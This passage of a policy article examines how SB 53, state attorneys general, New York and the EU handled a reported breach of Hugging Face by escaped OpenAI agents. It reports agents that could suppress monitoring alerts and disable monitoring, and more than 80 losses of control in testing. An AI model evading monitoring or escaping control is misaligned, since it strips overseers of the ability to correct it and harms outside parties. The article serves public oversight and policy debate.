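| OpenAI finds that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly | OpenAI reported it in October |
| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Unclear, since few details are public | OpenAI told the attorney general, who made it public in November |

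The fourth incident comes closest to SB 53's deception category because it involves a developer's own monitoring and agents that were doing actual work rather than being tested. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the public cannot check because developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The office will publish anonymized summaries from 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

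The confidential summaries of risks from internal use should be the office's best source on unreleased models, but the developer has a good deal of control over them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the statute, which lets a developer replace the usual three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" of its choosing. Because the summaries are confidential, state officials may know more than they can disclose. At the August hearing, though, the facts about Hugging Face came from the companies' own accounts.

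Outside investigators had to accept OpenAI's terms. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for the agents' logs. In a reply that his office published, he called the company's answer "insufficient" because it did not include them.

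### The attorney general's lawsuit

State attorneys general got further by using powers unrelated to frontier AI laws. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general and 14 others demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition included Utah, where HB 286 had died in the Senate. Alabama followed with a subpoena that month. States without a law like SB 53 therefore acted before California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (Reuters, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

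California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before it that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had been transparent about it. No court has tested either side's account.

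The complaint's cover page lists California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta's claim that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" closely resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, so the new law would have been an obvious basis for it. He may have preferred the older laws because they are broader. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on how carefully a company worded its framework.

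The fines alone would hardly matter to OpenAI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 known losses of control as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people who relied on a misleading statement, and the total would then be far higher.

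### Second thoughts about the compromise

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, said SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start on mandatory audits and to require more precautions against loss of control. Both men had an interest in defending the bill, and Wiener was running for Congress. SB 1047 might also have been in court through 2025 and 2026. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act is a clearer comparison. Its definition of an incident was wider than SB 53's and did not require anyone to be hurt, so the breach fits it much better.

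Some of the people who had resisted a stronger law have also moved toward stricter rules. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That conduct matches the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but the passage covers monitoring, not reports to the state. Fortune cited an expert who thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. Governor Newsom signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047, which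 he vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

The law's defenders reasonably answer that SB 53 was a first step meant to produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes this view. It lists choices California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports, and recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In the law's first summer, though, the evidence came from a victim, the developers, journalists and subpoenas.

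Outside researchers may have more influence over these choices than they had over the statute. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Developers have hired from the same circle. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

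### Europe's powers and New York's start date

The European rules would probably have treated the breach differently. The five-day deadline in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, applies to serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is injured. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear whether the rules apply to the unreleased model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A report would have gone to the AI Office, so the European public also depends on what developers choose to publish.

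The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's admission. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general had to go to court to seek the information he wanted, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't supply it. Arnold and Llerena expect the AI Office to collect information that would be useful to American officials, and the act allows the Commission to share it with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

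New York's law would not have closed the gap in California's because, as Arnold and Llerena note, California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically. The narrow definition Wiener accepted in 2025 has thus spread to two more states. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably still not count as an incident, so New York's shorter deadline would not help. The state's new office could change that by regulation. If it required reports of escapes that injure nobody, OpenAI would have to tell New York about incidents it does not have to report to California, its home state.
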